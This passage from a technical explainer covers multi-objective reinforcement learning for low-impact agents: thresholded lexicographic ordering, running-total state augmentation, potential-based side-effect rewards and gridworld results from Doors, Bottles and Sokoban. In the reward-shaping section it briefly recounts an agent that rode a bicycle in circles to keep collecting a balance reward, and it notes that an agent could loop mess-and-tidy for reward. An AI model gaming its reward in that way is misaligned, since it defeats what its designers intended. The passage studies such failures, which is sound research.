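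This is also why TLQ lacks Q-learning's guarantee. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. The equation works for ordinary returns because earlier rewards don't affect which continuation is best. If one continuation earns 8 points and another earns 6, the first is still better after adding 10 earlier points to both.

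With a threshold, adding the same past rewards to two continuations can reverse their order. The quick way is worth (−5, 6) and the careful way is worth (−1, 3), and TLO prefers the quick way. When the robot adds the (−4, 0) from the morning, the totals become (−9, 6) and (−5, 3), and TLO prefers the careful way.

Plain lexicographic ordering doesn't have this problem, since adding the same vector to both options never changes their order. Shakerinava and colleagues call the relevant condition memorylessness, meaning that past events do not affect preferences. They show that adding it to the three axioms in Hausner's result extends the result to rewards collected over time. Learning is correspondingly easier with plain lexicographic ordering, and *Lexicographic multiobjective reinforcement learning* proves that its algorithms converge in this case.

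Other non-linear ways of combining objectives also make the past relevant. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, describe a taxi robot with three time slots, starting in neighbourhood A. It can complete three rides in A, or drive to B and complete two there, or complete one in each. If the owner wants a fair balance, the taxi should give one ride in A and then drive to B. The taxi is in A both before and after that first ride, so the right action depends on whether it has already given a ride there.

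### Keeping a running total

The agent can solve this by remembering what it has spent. Vamplew and colleagues add up the reward vectors that the agent has received so far in the episode. If $P$ is this total, the agent applies TLO to

$$U(s,a) = P + Q(s,a)$$

The robot that knocked over four objects in the morning now adds −4 to both side-effect estimates and chooses the careful way. In general, the Q-values must also depend on the running total $P$, because it affects what the agent will do later and therefore the rewards it can expect. The agent keeps separate estimates for each combination of environmental state and running total, which Vamplew and colleagues call the augmented state, a term they take from Peter Geibel.

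They tested the idea in Deep Sea Treasure with a threshold of −16 on time, for which the best policy is the 14-step trip to the treasure worth 50. After 13 steps, the submarine is directly above this treasure and should move down. But it could reach the treasure worth 124 in another 6 steps. An agent that looks only at future costs compares −6 with the threshold of −16, finds that the larger treasure qualifies, and turns right. The trip then takes 19 steps and misses the threshold.

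The mistake also spoils earlier decisions. When the submarine is three steps out, the largest treasure is 16 steps away, which appears to meet the threshold, so the agent plans to go there. But from the starting point, the same plan takes 19 steps, which is too many. The agent learns that heading out misses the threshold, so it settles for a small treasure near the start. It meets the time threshold but leaves most of the allowed time unused.

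Vamplew and colleagues ran each version of the agent 20 times, for 10,000 episodes per run, without discounting. The agent that used the running total converged to the 14-step trip, while the agent without it did very poorly on treasure. Both agents had the same ordering rule and threshold, so the comparison isolates the effect of accounting for past rewards.

Deep Sea Treasure is a simple case because nothing in it is random. Once the agent settles on a deterministic policy, it always reaches a given state with the same running total. It must still add $P$ when choosing an action, but it doesn't need separate Q-values for different totals. When actions have random results, even the full augmented state may not be enough to find the policy with the best average outcome. Ding and colleagues examine how far this is due to Q-learning's local decisions.

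### Restoring the Bellman equation

Peng and colleagues derive a version of the Bellman equation that includes the past. Their aim is to maximise the expected scalarised return (ESR), which is the utility of each episode's outcome, averaged over episodes. Without discounting, the best achievable value from state $s$, with running total $P$ and $t$ steps left, is

$$V^*(s,P,t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} \Pr(s'\mid s,a)\, V^*\big(s',\, P + r(s,a),\, t-1\big)$$

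When no steps remain, the value is $W(P)$, the utility of the final total. The agent applies the non-linear function only once, at the end, instead of to each partial estimate.

Tercan and Prabhu use the same idea to turn a problem with a threshold into an ordinary single-reward problem. In their example, a driver crosses a country on toll roads, and an employer reimburses the tolls up to a budget, so the driver has no reason to spend less than the budget. The augmented state consists of the current city and the money left. The driver receives no reward until the journey ends. If the tolls stayed within the budget, the reward is the pleasure of arriving in the final city, which is always positive. Otherwise, it is a penalty proportional to the overspending.

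This reward scores a finished journey much as the function $F$ in the previous section scores a policy. Tercan and Prabhu prove that it ranks journeys in the same order as TLO. Standard learning methods and their convergence proofs then apply.

This reward can still be hard to learn from. Until the agent learns to stay within the budget, every finished journey ends in a penalty, while driving around forever brings no penalty, so the agent can get stuck avoiding its destination. With several thresholds, the designer can again add them one at a time, but Tercan and Prabhu note that it is hard to tell whether the thresholds are impossible to meet together or the agent is just slow to learn.

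The agent can equally well store the return it still needs to reach a threshold. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, adds this quantity to the state and maximises the probability of reaching the threshold. In his main example, a traveller wants the best chance of arriving within a time budget, and the best route for this may differ from the one with the lowest average travel time. His formulation has no second objective, so it has no step for choosing the most productive of the acceptable policies.

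The limit determines what the agent needs to remember. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) gives first priority to the largest single cost on a route, so its augmented state contains the largest cost so far instead of the total. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds a variable to the state of a constrained MDP and adjusts it at every step according to the constraint.

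### The cost of remembering

Augmentation enlarges the problem because the agent has to learn what to do in each state for every running total it might have. Vamplew and colleagues note that this can slow learning. Peng and colleagues calculate the cost for their planning algorithm, which knows how the environment works and rounds the totals to keep their number finite. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, $H$ steps, $d$ objectives and rounding to multiples of $\alpha$, the running time grows in proportion to

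$$|S|^2\,|A|\,(H/\alpha)^d$$

For an episode of 100 steps with up to one point per objective at each step, rounding to whole points gives about 10,000 possible totals for two objectives and a million for three. Both are far fewer than the number of possible histories, which grows exponentially with episode length. The calculation also runs well in parallel. In the reported experiments, a graphics processor ran it about 560 times faster than a conventional 16-core processor.

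TLO can need much less memory than this when the side-effect objective is a simple count. With a threshold of −5, the robot only needs to count the objects it has knocked over, and it can stop counting at six. Once it has exceeded the limit, it should avoid every further object, no matter how far over it is. It can also ignore the boxes it has already delivered, since they add the same number to every option. The count has seven possible values, so the augmented problem has only seven times as many states. If the impact measure takes fractional values, there is no such short list of totals, and the designer has to decide how coarsely to round them.

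Rounding is risky near a threshold. The guarantee that Peng and colleagues prove requires a smooth utility function, where a small change in the total changes utility only slightly. A hard threshold violates this condition because a tiny rounding error can move an episode across the threshold.

Their algorithm still runs without the guarantee, and they tested it on a softened threshold. In a 15-by-15 grid, an agent had 20 steps to collect resources while avoiding enemies. Its score was the number of resources collected, minus the cube of any damage beyond 2 points. The algorithm averaged 3.4, against 1.44 for the best of four alternatives. That alternative also took past rewards into account when choosing actions, so the gap suggests that how an agent plans with its running total also matters. The gap does not measure the benefit of remembering past rewards.

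### Rewards along the way and rewards at the end

Tercan and Prabhu classify objectives to help predict when TLQ will fail. An endpoint objective gives rewards only in terminal states, where an episode ends. A path objective gives a reward in at least one other state. They also call an objective terminating if an episode that never ends scores worse than one that does, which gives the agent a reason to finish. A penalty of 1 point per step is both a path objective and a terminating one.

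Deep Sea Treasure can fall into either class, depending on which objective has the threshold. In an earlier experiment by Vamplew and other colleagues, the threshold was on treasure, an endpoint objective, and time ranked last. TLQ worked in that setup. In the 20-run comparison, the threshold was on time, a path objective, and the agent without a running total failed.

Tercan and Prabhu found that TLQ can also fail to learn a good policy when an objective gives reward only at the endpoint. In their maze, the goal is two steps from the start, with a penalty tile in between, and a detour around the tile takes four steps. The first objective rewards only reaching the goal. The second only penalises stepping on bad tiles, so it gives the agent no reason to finish. A good policy would take the detour, but TLQ cannot learn this policy with one threshold for the whole maze.

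Discounting causes much of the difficulty. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.9. The step into the goal is worth 100, but stepping onto the penalty tile at the start is worth 90, because the goal is one step further on. The first step of the detour is worth 72.9. If the designer sets the threshold at 100, only the step into the goal meets it. Everywhere else, the agent has to maximise the first objective, so it takes the shortest path across the penalty tile and ignores the second objective.

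Lowering the threshold to 70 allows the first step of the detour, but it also allows pushing against the edge of the grid, which leaves the agent where it is. The estimate for pushing against the edge is 81, because it assumes that the agent will then go straight to the goal across the penalty tile. The second objective rules out that route, so the agent can stay at the start indefinitely while its estimates still put the goal three steps away. The tie-break in Vamplew and colleagues' definition of TLO doesn't help, because it favours the 81 over the detour's 72.9.

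Removing the discount makes every action worth 100, since the agent can always go to the goal later. All actions then meet the threshold, and neither objective gives the agent a reason to move. Deep Sea Treasure with the threshold on treasure avoids this problem because its second objective penalizes every step.

Slack doesn't solve the problem either. At the start, the detour is worth 17.1 less than the direct route, so the slack must be at least 17.1 to allow it. In the square beside the goal, standing still is worth 10 less than finishing, so the slack must be below 10 to rule it out. Tercan and Prabhu show that both conditions can hold only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, but designers usually set it close to 1.

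They also tried carrying back the value of the action the agent would actually take. This removes the false optimism but makes the estimates unstable. When the agent chooses to stand still, it makes no progress, so the estimated value of standing still falls. Once that estimate drops below the threshold, the agent starts moving again, the estimate recovers, and the cycle repeats. A buffer around the threshold can stop the policy from oscillating, but the quality of the result then depends on the agent's initial estimates. Tercan and Prabhu later developed a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly.

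A larger maze shows a difficulty besides reaching the goal. It has four rows of bad tiles, two with a penalty of 5 and two with a penalty of 4, and avoiding any row takes two extra steps. A designer might want the agent to avoid only the worse tiles. But estimates for the first objective rise as the agent approaches the goal, so a threshold low enough to allow a detour at the start allows detours everywhere later, including around the milder tiles. Slack has the reverse problem, because a slack large enough for a detour near the goal also allows detours earlier.

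Discounting creates a different problem for a budget. With a discount factor of 0.9, five objects knocked over on the first step count as 5 points, but five knocked over ten steps later count as only about 1.7. A discounted threshold of −5 would therefore allow 14 objects to be knocked over at the later step. Tercan and Prabhu note, for the toll budget, that the discounted equivalent of a fixed budget depends on the route taken. A designer who wants to limit the number of objects knocked over should therefore leave the side-effect objective undiscounted, which is straightforward if every episode ends.

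A penalty for each side effect as it happens is a path objective. It is also usually non-terminating, since a robot that stands still does no damage. TLQ therefore fails without a running total when a low-impact agent puts such a penalty first. The allowance of five objects is the same kind of limit as the 16 steps in Deep Sea Treasure.

The designer could turn the penalty into an endpoint objective by inspecting the room once, at the end of the episode. Vamplew and colleagues note that an agent doesn't need augmentation if every reward before the last step is zero. If the task objective also penalizes each step, this gives the combination that worked in Deep Sea Treasure. But the agent would learn about a broken vase only when the episode ended, and the state would have to show that the vase was broken. If the state does show the damage, the designer can also avoid augmentation by giving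 impact rewards at every step, as long as the agent can read their running total from the current state.

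## Measuring impact as a change in potential

In the examples so far, the side-effect objective subtracts a point for every object the robot knocks over. The robot gets no credit for standing an object up again, and it has to remember how many it has knocked over. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* uses a reward that depends only on the state of the surroundings before and after each step.

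The designer chooses a reference state, such as the room as the robot found it, and a distance $d$ from that state. The potential of a state is its distance with a minus sign in front:

$$\Phi(s) = -d(s, s_{\text{ref}})$$

If the distance is the number of objects on the floor, a room with three fallen objects has a potential of −3. The side-effect reward for a step is the change in potential:

$$r_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

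Knocking over a fourth object lowers the potential from −3 to −4, so the robot receives −1. Standing an object up again earns +1. A step that changes nothing earns 0, even with three objects still on the floor.

### Why repaired damage costs nothing

Without discounting, the rewards for an episode of $H$ steps add up to

$$\big(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\big(\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots+\big(\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_{H-1})\big)=\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0)$$

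This is a telescoping sum: every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the episode begins in the reference state, $\Phi(s_0)$ is 0 and the total is the final potential.

Suppose the robot knocks over two objects, walks on, and then stands one of them back up. The potential starts at 0 and then goes to −1, −2, −2 and −1, so the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and +1. The rewards add up to −1, which matches the one object still on the floor.

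Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same property in terms of cycles. When a sequence of steps returns to its starting state, the undiscounted rewards sum to zero, so the robot gains nothing by knocking over a vase in order to stand it up again. If the designer rewarded tidying without penalizing mess, the robot could collect that reward forever by repeatedly making a mess and tidying it up.

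The reward treats permanent and temporary damage differently without a separate rule about permanence. In the Farama Foundation's *Breakable-Bottles*, a public implementation of two tasks from the 2021 work, an agent carries bottles along a row of five squares. It can carry two at a time, but then it sometimes drops one. In one version, the agent can pick up a dropped bottle and recover the lost point. In the other, the bottle breaks, so the agent cannot recover the point during that episode.

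### The Doors gridworld

The 2021 work also introduced Doors, a small grid in which the agent must walk from a start square to a goal. It can go around through a corridor in 10 actions or straight down through two doors. Opening or closing a door takes one action. The direct route takes 6 actions if the agent leaves the doors open and 8 if it closes them after passing through. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) reused the environment in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* and described the 8-action route as the desired solution.

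The task objective awards 50 points for reaching the goal and deducts 1 point for each action. The potential is 0 when all the doors are closed and −1 when at least one is open. Opening a door when all are closed therefore earns −1, and closing the only open door earns +1.

A more familiar kind of penalty applies at every step and depends on the state the agent is in. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines its impact penalty this way. In Doors, the corresponding penalty would be 1 point for every action that ends with a door open.

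Suppose the agent passes through a doorway in a single move. On the 8-action route, it opens the first door, walks through, closes the door and takes another step, then does the same at the second door. A door is open after four of the eight actions. If the agent leaves both doors open, the route takes six actions, and at least one door is open after each of them.

| Route | Actions | Task objective | Penalty per step with a door open | Change in potential |
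|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Doors left open | 6 | 44 | −6 | −1 |
| Doors closed behind | 8 | 42 | −4 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0 and the per-step penalty, only the corridor meets the threshold, so the agent takes the long way round. If the potential-based reward replaces the penalty, the corridor scores 0, and so does going through the doors and closing them. TLO then chooses between the two routes by task performance, and the agent takes the one through the doors.

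A designer could get the same result from the per-step penalty by lowering the threshold to −4, but the right threshold depends on how long the agent takes to walk through a doorway. In a larger grid where each doorway took three moves and the corridor took 14, the closed-door route would take 12 actions and still be faster than the corridor, but it would score −8 and miss the threshold. If the threshold were −5 in the original grid, the agent would close only the first door and finish in 7 actions. With the potential-based reward, any threshold above −1 and up to 0 selects the closed-door route in any grid where that route is faster than the corridor, including both of these.

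The per-step penalty is also smaller for late damage. A robot that breaks a vase on the first step of a 100-step episode loses 100 points, but it loses only 1 point if it breaks the vase on the last step. Under the potential-based reward, it loses 1 point in both cases.

The choice of measure matters even without TLO. Under the per-step penalty, the closed-door route never has the highest weighted sum, because it beats the corridor only if the weight $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and beats leaving the doors open only if $\lambda$ is above 1. Under the potential-based reward, it has the highest weighted sum for any $\lambda$ above 2. Doors therefore supports the potential-based reward more than the ordering rule. TLO's advantage here is that the designer doesn't have to work out how many actions a closed door is worth.

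Some other ways of combining objectives assume that side-effect values are never positive, but repairs have positive values. One rule that Smith and colleagues tested squares the side-effect value and negates the result, so that large violations count for much more than small ones. Once a door is open, closing it has a future side-effect value of +1 and leaving it open has a value of 0. The rule turns these into −1 and 0, so it penalizes the repair as if it were damage. TLO avoids this problem because it only compares the values and clips the high ones.

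### What the agent still has to remember

A threshold on a whole episode normally requires the agent to keep track of $P$, the rewards it has received so far. The potential-based reward telescopes at every point in the episode, so after $t$ steps the side-effect entry of $P$ is

$$P_t = \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every episode starts with the same potential, the agent can calculate $P_t$ from the current state. Any two histories that lead to the same state give the same total, so the agent doesn't need separate Q-values for different totals.

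The potential-based reward has this property even when events are random, unlike the step count in Deep Sea Treasure. In the bottle task, the trip on which a bottle fell does not matter, because the state already includes the bottle's location.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that Q-learning may still need the running total when it chooses an action. In Doors, for example, suppose the threshold is 0 and the agent has just walked through the first door. Closing it has a future side-effect value of +1, and walking on has a value of 0. The values tie when clipped at 0, so an agent that compares only future values walks on to save time. It then learns that opening a door ends in a total of −1, and it takes the corridor instead. An agent that adds the running total, $P = -1$, compares totals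 of 0 and −1 and closes the door.

With the running total included, the quantity that the agent compares has a simple meaning:

$$P_t + Q(s_t,a) = E\big[\Phi(s_H)\big] - \Phi(s_0)$$

This is the expected potential at the end of the episode minus the potential at the start. Measuring the change once at the end would give the same totals, but rewarding each change as it happens lets the agent learn immediately which action broke the vase.

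The method also helps when rewards are no longer available after training, a problem that Vamplew and Foale identify. An agent that tracks past rewards still needs to receive them, even when it has stopped learning. A robot may have trained with rewards calculated from a laboratory's thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors, which its owner's house won't have. With a potential-based reward, the robot can calculate the running total from its own observations, as long as they include everything the distance measures. If only the laboratory's sensors could detect a fallen object, the problem remains. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a separate model to predict the missing rewards.

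The environment's state must include the information that the agent no longer stores separately. Farama Foundation's version of the bottle task has 360 possible states, which combine five locations, three possible numbers of bottles in hand, three possible numbers delivered, and eight patterns of dropped bottles on the three middle squares. Without the record of dropped bottles, it would have 45. If the agent can retrieve dropped bottles, it needs that record anyway to find them.

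### What discounting does

The cancellation requires each potential to have the same weight both times it appears. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent opens a door on its first action and closes it on its third. Opening the door adds a penalty of 1 point, but closing it removes only 0.81, so a door that ends up closed still adds 0.19. The total penalty for the closed-door route is about 0.31. With a threshold of 0, the agent would again go round through the corridor.

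Rearranging the discounted sum shows what has happened:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{H-1}\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t)$$

The last term is a small penalty for every step in which the surroundings differ from the reference state, so discounting partly restores the per-step penalty. The running total is also no longer a function of the state, since an agent that has opened and closed a door has a lower total than one that never touched it.

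A designer can restore the cancellation by using the reward $\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. The discounted total is then $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$, so repaired damage again adds no penalty. But the penalty for lasting damage now shrinks as the episode gets longer. In Doors, the penalty for leaving both doors open is about 0.53 if the agent finishes in 6 actions and 0.48 if it finishes in 7. The agent could therefore leave both doors open and still meet a threshold of −0.5 by wasting one step, and it would finish sooner than if it had closed them. The running total would also depend on the time, so the agent would need a clock as well as the state.

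Doors and the bottle tasks avoid both problems by using no discounting, which works because their episodes end.

### How this differs from reward shaping

The discounted expression $\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ comes from reward shaping, a technique for speeding up learning in which the designer adds extra rewards to guide the agent towards promising states. If these rewards are poorly chosen, the agent may pursue them and neglect the task. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal. Its designers had added a reward for staying balanced, and it learned to ride in circles to keep collecting that reward.

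Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a potential-based reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This seems to imply that such a reward could never make an agent more careful.

The answer lies in what happens at the end of an episode. Mannion and colleagues extended the proof to several objectives. When the agent goes on acting forever with discounting, shaping changes every policy's value on an objective by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. All comparisons between policies stay as they were, so the Pareto front contains the same policies. When episodes end after $H$ steps, there is one more term:

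$$\gamma^H \sum_{s} \Pr(s_H = s)\,\Phi(s)$$

The discounted average potential of the final state depends on the policy, so it could change which policies dominate others. Mannion and colleagues eliminate it by giving every terminal state zero potential, or by adding an extra final step that leads to a state with zero potential.

They checked the result in Deep Sea Treasure, using a helpful potential that guided the submarine along the best routes and a harmful one that drew it towards a corner far from any treasure. Over 30 runs, the helpful potential sped up learning and the harmful one slowed it down. Weighted Q-learning found the same two policies with either potential or with none. In a version with a convex Pareto front, it found all ten policies each time.

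Mannion and colleagues eliminate the term that, for a low-impact agent, is the entire measure of impact. If a designer followed their rule in Doors and set the final potential to 0, an agent that left the doors open would lose a point when it opened the first one and get the point back when the episode ended. Every route would score 0 on side effects, so TLO would select the fastest, which leaves both doors open.

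The potential also has a different role in each method. In shaping, it is a hint that the designer adds to the agent's existing reward, and a proof shows that the hint doesn't alter the goal. In the 2021 method, the change in potential is a separate objective that TLO ranks above the task, and the designer wants it to alter the agent's choices.

This limits how much of reward shaping a designer can use. If a robot works indefinitely and never reaches a final state, and the potential is bounded, the discounted shaping form gives every policy the same side-effect value, so the side-effect objective has no influence on which policy is chosen. The plain difference still has some influence, but only through the small per-step penalty that discounting introduces.

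### What the final potential leaves out

Because the total depends only on where the episode ends, it leaves out harm that the agent reverses before then. A robot might block a fire exit for an hour and then clear it, or unplug someone's telephone and plug it back in. Both episodes score 0 if nothing else in the measured state has changed. A per-step penalty would count the hour that the exit was blocked. A designer who cares about both temporary and lasting harm could use two side-effect objectives, since TLO can rank more than two objectives, but the per-step one would bring back the need to track past rewards.

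Repairs also count no matter who makes them. Suppose the robot may leave at most five objects on the floor, and its owner follows it around picking up what it knocks over. Each time the owner picks up an object, the potential rises by 1 and the robot can knock over another. It could knock over a hundred in a day and still meet a threshold of −5, because the threshold limits only the mess left at the end of the day. A designer who wanted to limit the number of accidents could instead set a threshold on the count of objects knocked over.

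Other omissions come from the choice of distance. In Doors, the distance covers only the doors, so scratching the paint or letting the cat out would not change the potential unless the designer had included them. Once one door is open, opening the other doesn't change the potential either. In Sokoban, another of the 2021 environments, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the potential is −1 whenever the box is out of its original position. The potential is therefore the same whether the box is permanently stuck in a corner or the agent could still push it back. Whether the agent can push the box back affects the total only if it does so.

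The designer also has to exclude some changes from the distance. Reaching the goal in Doors changes the agent's position, so a distance that included position would count success as a side effect. The 2018 work on relative reachability gives the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. If the distance counts broken eggs, the threshold has to allow for them, and the agent could use that allowance to break something else. If the distance ignores eggs, the threshold doesn't limit how many the agent breaks.

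Rewarding repairs can encourage ones that most people would welcome, such as closing a door behind you, but it can also work against the task. *AI Safety Gridworlds* warns that low-impact measures may encourage an agent to restore the default outcome after it has achieved its goal. If the distance included the position of a delivered box, carrying the box back would earn +1. This can't happen in Doors because the episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal. A robot that stays switched on after a delivery would need another safeguard, such as a distance that ignores the box.

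## What the gridworld experiments found

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* combined TLO with a potential-based reward in four small environments: Doors, Sokoban, and two versions of a bottle-carrying task, Breakable Bottles and Unbreakable Bottles. The tasks are simple enough that a reader can work out most of the scores by hand and tell from an agent's score what it learned to do.

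### The tasks and the hidden score

In both bottle tasks, the supply of bottles is at one end of the five-square row and the destination is at the other. The agent can move left, move right or pick up a bottle. It loses 1 point per action, earns 25 points for each bottle it delivers, and finishes when it has delivered two. Carrying both bottles at once takes 6 actions, for a task total of 44. Carrying them one at a time takes 14 actions, for a total of 36.

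Carrying two bottles at once is quicker but riskier. The agent has a 10% chance of dropping one on each of the three middle squares, so it drops a bottle on about 27% of these trips. In Unbreakable Bottles, it can pick the bottle up again with one extra action, so carrying two is still the better plan. In Breakable Bottles, the dropped bottle is lost and the agent has to fetch another, so a careful agent makes two trips with one bottle each.

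In Sokoban, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent again loses 1 point per step. Pushing the box down is quick but traps it permanently in a corner. Pushing it left takes more steps, but the agent can undo the move.

Each environment also has a performance score that the agent never receives. It equals the task total minus 50 points for every bottle left on the floor, 25 for every wall touching the box at the end, or 10 for every door left open. The quick route in Sokoban earns 46 on the task, but the box ends up against two walls, so the hidden score is −4. The method used in the 2021 work comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* and represents a situation in which a designer cares about the box but forgot to include it in the task reward. If the agent received the hidden score as its reward, the reward would no longer have this omission, and ordinary Q-learning could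 learn the careful route.

Smith and colleagues reran the four tasks with modified code. They describe the side-effect reward in two ways. In the first, the reward is −1 when a bottle is on the floor and 0 otherwise, which sounds like a penalty for every step. In the second, the reward is the change in potential. Their graphs fit the second description. Early in training, the Breakable Bottles agents took dozens of actions per episode, so a per-step penalty would have produced averages far below −1, but the average side-effect total stayed above about −0.6. The Farama Foundation's public version of the bottle tasks also uses a potential-based penalty. The first description probably refers to the potential itself.

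### The ordering rules after training

The 2021 work compared several rules based on lexicographic ordering with an ordinary Q-learning agent that had only the task reward. One rule, TLO-A (the A stands for "alignment"), sets a threshold only on the side-effect objective, as in the two-objective examples so far. Another sets thresholds on both objectives and prioritizes meeting both over any further gains.

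With a side-effect threshold of −5, TLO-A lets the robot knock over five objects to deliver one more box, choosing (−5, 5) over (0, 4). The designer could prevent this by also setting a task threshold of, say, three boxes and using the unclipped side-effect value as the first tie-breaker. Both options would then meet both thresholds, and the robot would choose the one that damages nothing. But the designer would have to decide in advance how many boxes are enough.

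According to Smith and colleagues, TLO-A performed best in the 2021 comparison, so they used it as their benchmark. They trained every agent for 5,000 episodes, switched off learning, and measured performance again. They repeated each experiment 100 times. Among the competitors were an agent that maximised the plain sum of the two objectives and several that used smooth curves instead of a threshold. The most successful curve was split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA). These are the average hidden scores after training:

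| Environment | TLO-A | SFELLA | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 36.0 | 36.0 | 27.4 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.7 |
| Sokoban | 40.0 | 4.4 | −4.0 |
| Doors | 43.0 | 43.0 | 25.0 |

TLO-A learned the careful policy in every task. It made two trips with the breakable bottles, which gives exactly 36. With the unbreakable ones it carried two at a time, dropped 0.3 bottles per episode on average and picked them up again, which gives about 43.7. In Sokoban it took the longer route. The two routes have different side-effect totals only if the agent finishes with the box back in its original place, so it must have learned to put the box back. In Doors it closed the doors behind it. (The score is 43 instead of the 42 calculated earlier, apparently because the environment doesn't charge for the final step.)

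The agent that maximized a plain sum of task reward and impact penalty failed wherever the quicker policy left lasting damage. It carried two breakable bottles at once, pushed the box into the corner and left the doors open, because the extra steps needed to avoid the damage would have lowered the sum by more than the one-point impact penalty.

### Changing the units

Smith and colleagues also multiplied one objective at a time by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, without changing the hidden score. This tests whether TLO lets the designer avoid converting one objective's units into the other's.

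TLO-A's scores after training hardly changed in any environment, even when task rewards were 100 times larger, because multiplying every task value by 100 doesn't change their order.

When side-effect rewards were multiplied by 0.1 and the threshold was left unchanged, TLO-A's score fell from 40 to −4 in Sokoban and from 43 to 25 in Doors. In Sokoban, a displaced box had scored −1, which missed the threshold. It now scored −0.1, which met it, so the agent no longer had a reason to put the box back. Multiplying the rewards by 100 instead made the threshold too strict relative to them. In Unbreakable Bottles, the score after training fell to 37.8, close to the 36 that an agent gets by carrying one bottle at a time. In most runs the agent probably stopped carrying two bottles, although dropping one did no lasting harm.

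This shows that TLO-A's good results depend on a threshold that someone had already fitted to these rewards. It isn't an objection to the rule in principle, since a designer who changes the units should change the threshold too.

Weighted sums also performed better in the experiments than the table suggests. Adding 100 times the side-effect reward to the task reward is equivalent to using a weighted penalty with $\lambda = 100$. With that weight, the sum agent scored 36.0, 43.6, 40.0 and 43.0 after training, matching TLO-A in all four environments. This is expected because the hidden score is itself a weighted combination of the objectives, in which a unit of impact is worth between 10 and 50 points of task reward. Some weight can therefore usually select the policy with the best hidden score. None of the four environments tests TLO's theoretical advantage, which would require one like the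 cluttered room, where the policy the owner wants lies in a concave region.

Finding the weight still takes some trial and error. A weight of 10 was enough in Doors and almost always in Breakable Bottles, but in Sokoban the agent still pushed the box into the corner.

### A curve instead of a threshold

Smith and colleagues tried to do without a threshold for three reasons. A designer may not know where to put one. A threshold also drops an objective's priority from absolute to zero at a single point, which may not match what people want, since people tend to weigh losses more heavily as they get worse. And with dozens of objectives, a strict order of priority could become unworkable.

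SFELLA transforms the estimated value of each objective separately and adds the results:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(cx+1) & \text{if } x>0\\ 1-e^{-cx} & \text{if } x\le 0\end{cases}$$

The constant $c$ sets the scale, and the experiments used $c = 1$. Each additional unit of gain counts for less than the one before it, while each additional unit of loss counts for more. With this setting, a value of 10 becomes 2.4, and −10 becomes about −22,000.

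The curve doesn't rank the objectives by priority, but it can select policies that no weighted sum can. In the cluttered room, the options are Fast (−10, 10), Careful (−5, 4) and Idle (0, 0). With $c = 1$ for both objectives, the transformed side-effect values far outweigh the other objective's values, and Idle wins. If the designer sets $c$ to 0.1 for side effects, the scores are 0.68 for Fast, 0.96 for Careful and 0 for Idle, so Careful wins. The designer must therefore choose a scale instead of a threshold, and which policy wins depends heavily on that scale. Smith and colleagues designed the curve for values between about −3 and 3, but the values in these environments range much more widely.

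TLO-A left almost no room for improvement after training, so the researchers focused on the average hidden score over the 5,000 training episodes. The last column of the table shows the weighted sum with $\lambda = 100$.

| Environment | TLO-A | SFELLA | Plain sum | Sum with $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 1.8 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.1 | 28.0 | 28.8 | 27.4 |
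| Sokoban | 10.8 | −10.3 | −15.0 | 10.9 |
| Doors | 3.9 | 4.4 | −0.5 | 4.0 |

SFELLA did better than TLO-A in three environments, by a large margin only in Breakable Bottles, and far worse in Sokoban. In the 16 settings with a rescaled task objective, it was significantly better in ten and worse in five. In the 16 with a rescaled side-effect objective, it was significantly better in six and worse in two, although the accompanying text puts the number of significant improvements at five. The weighted sum with $\lambda = 100$ scored at least as well as TLO-A in every row, so smoothness may matter less here than giving the agent some reason to work on both objectives from the start.

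Performance during training matters if the agent learns in the place where it will work, because each mistake then breaks a real bottle. If it learns in a simulator, the first table is the relevant one, and SFELLA has no advantage in that table.

Smith and colleagues suggest that getting side effects right before pursuing the task may be especially important in Sokoban. Another possible explanation lies in SFELLA's formula. Early in training, an agent may estimate that a long route has a negative task value because it has been penalized for the steps but has not yet learned about the goal. SFELLA turns a task value of −5 into −147 and a side-effect value of −1 into −1.7, so the step penalties far outweigh the trapped box. When the task rewards were 100 times smaller, SFELLA learned the careful route and scored 40 after training.

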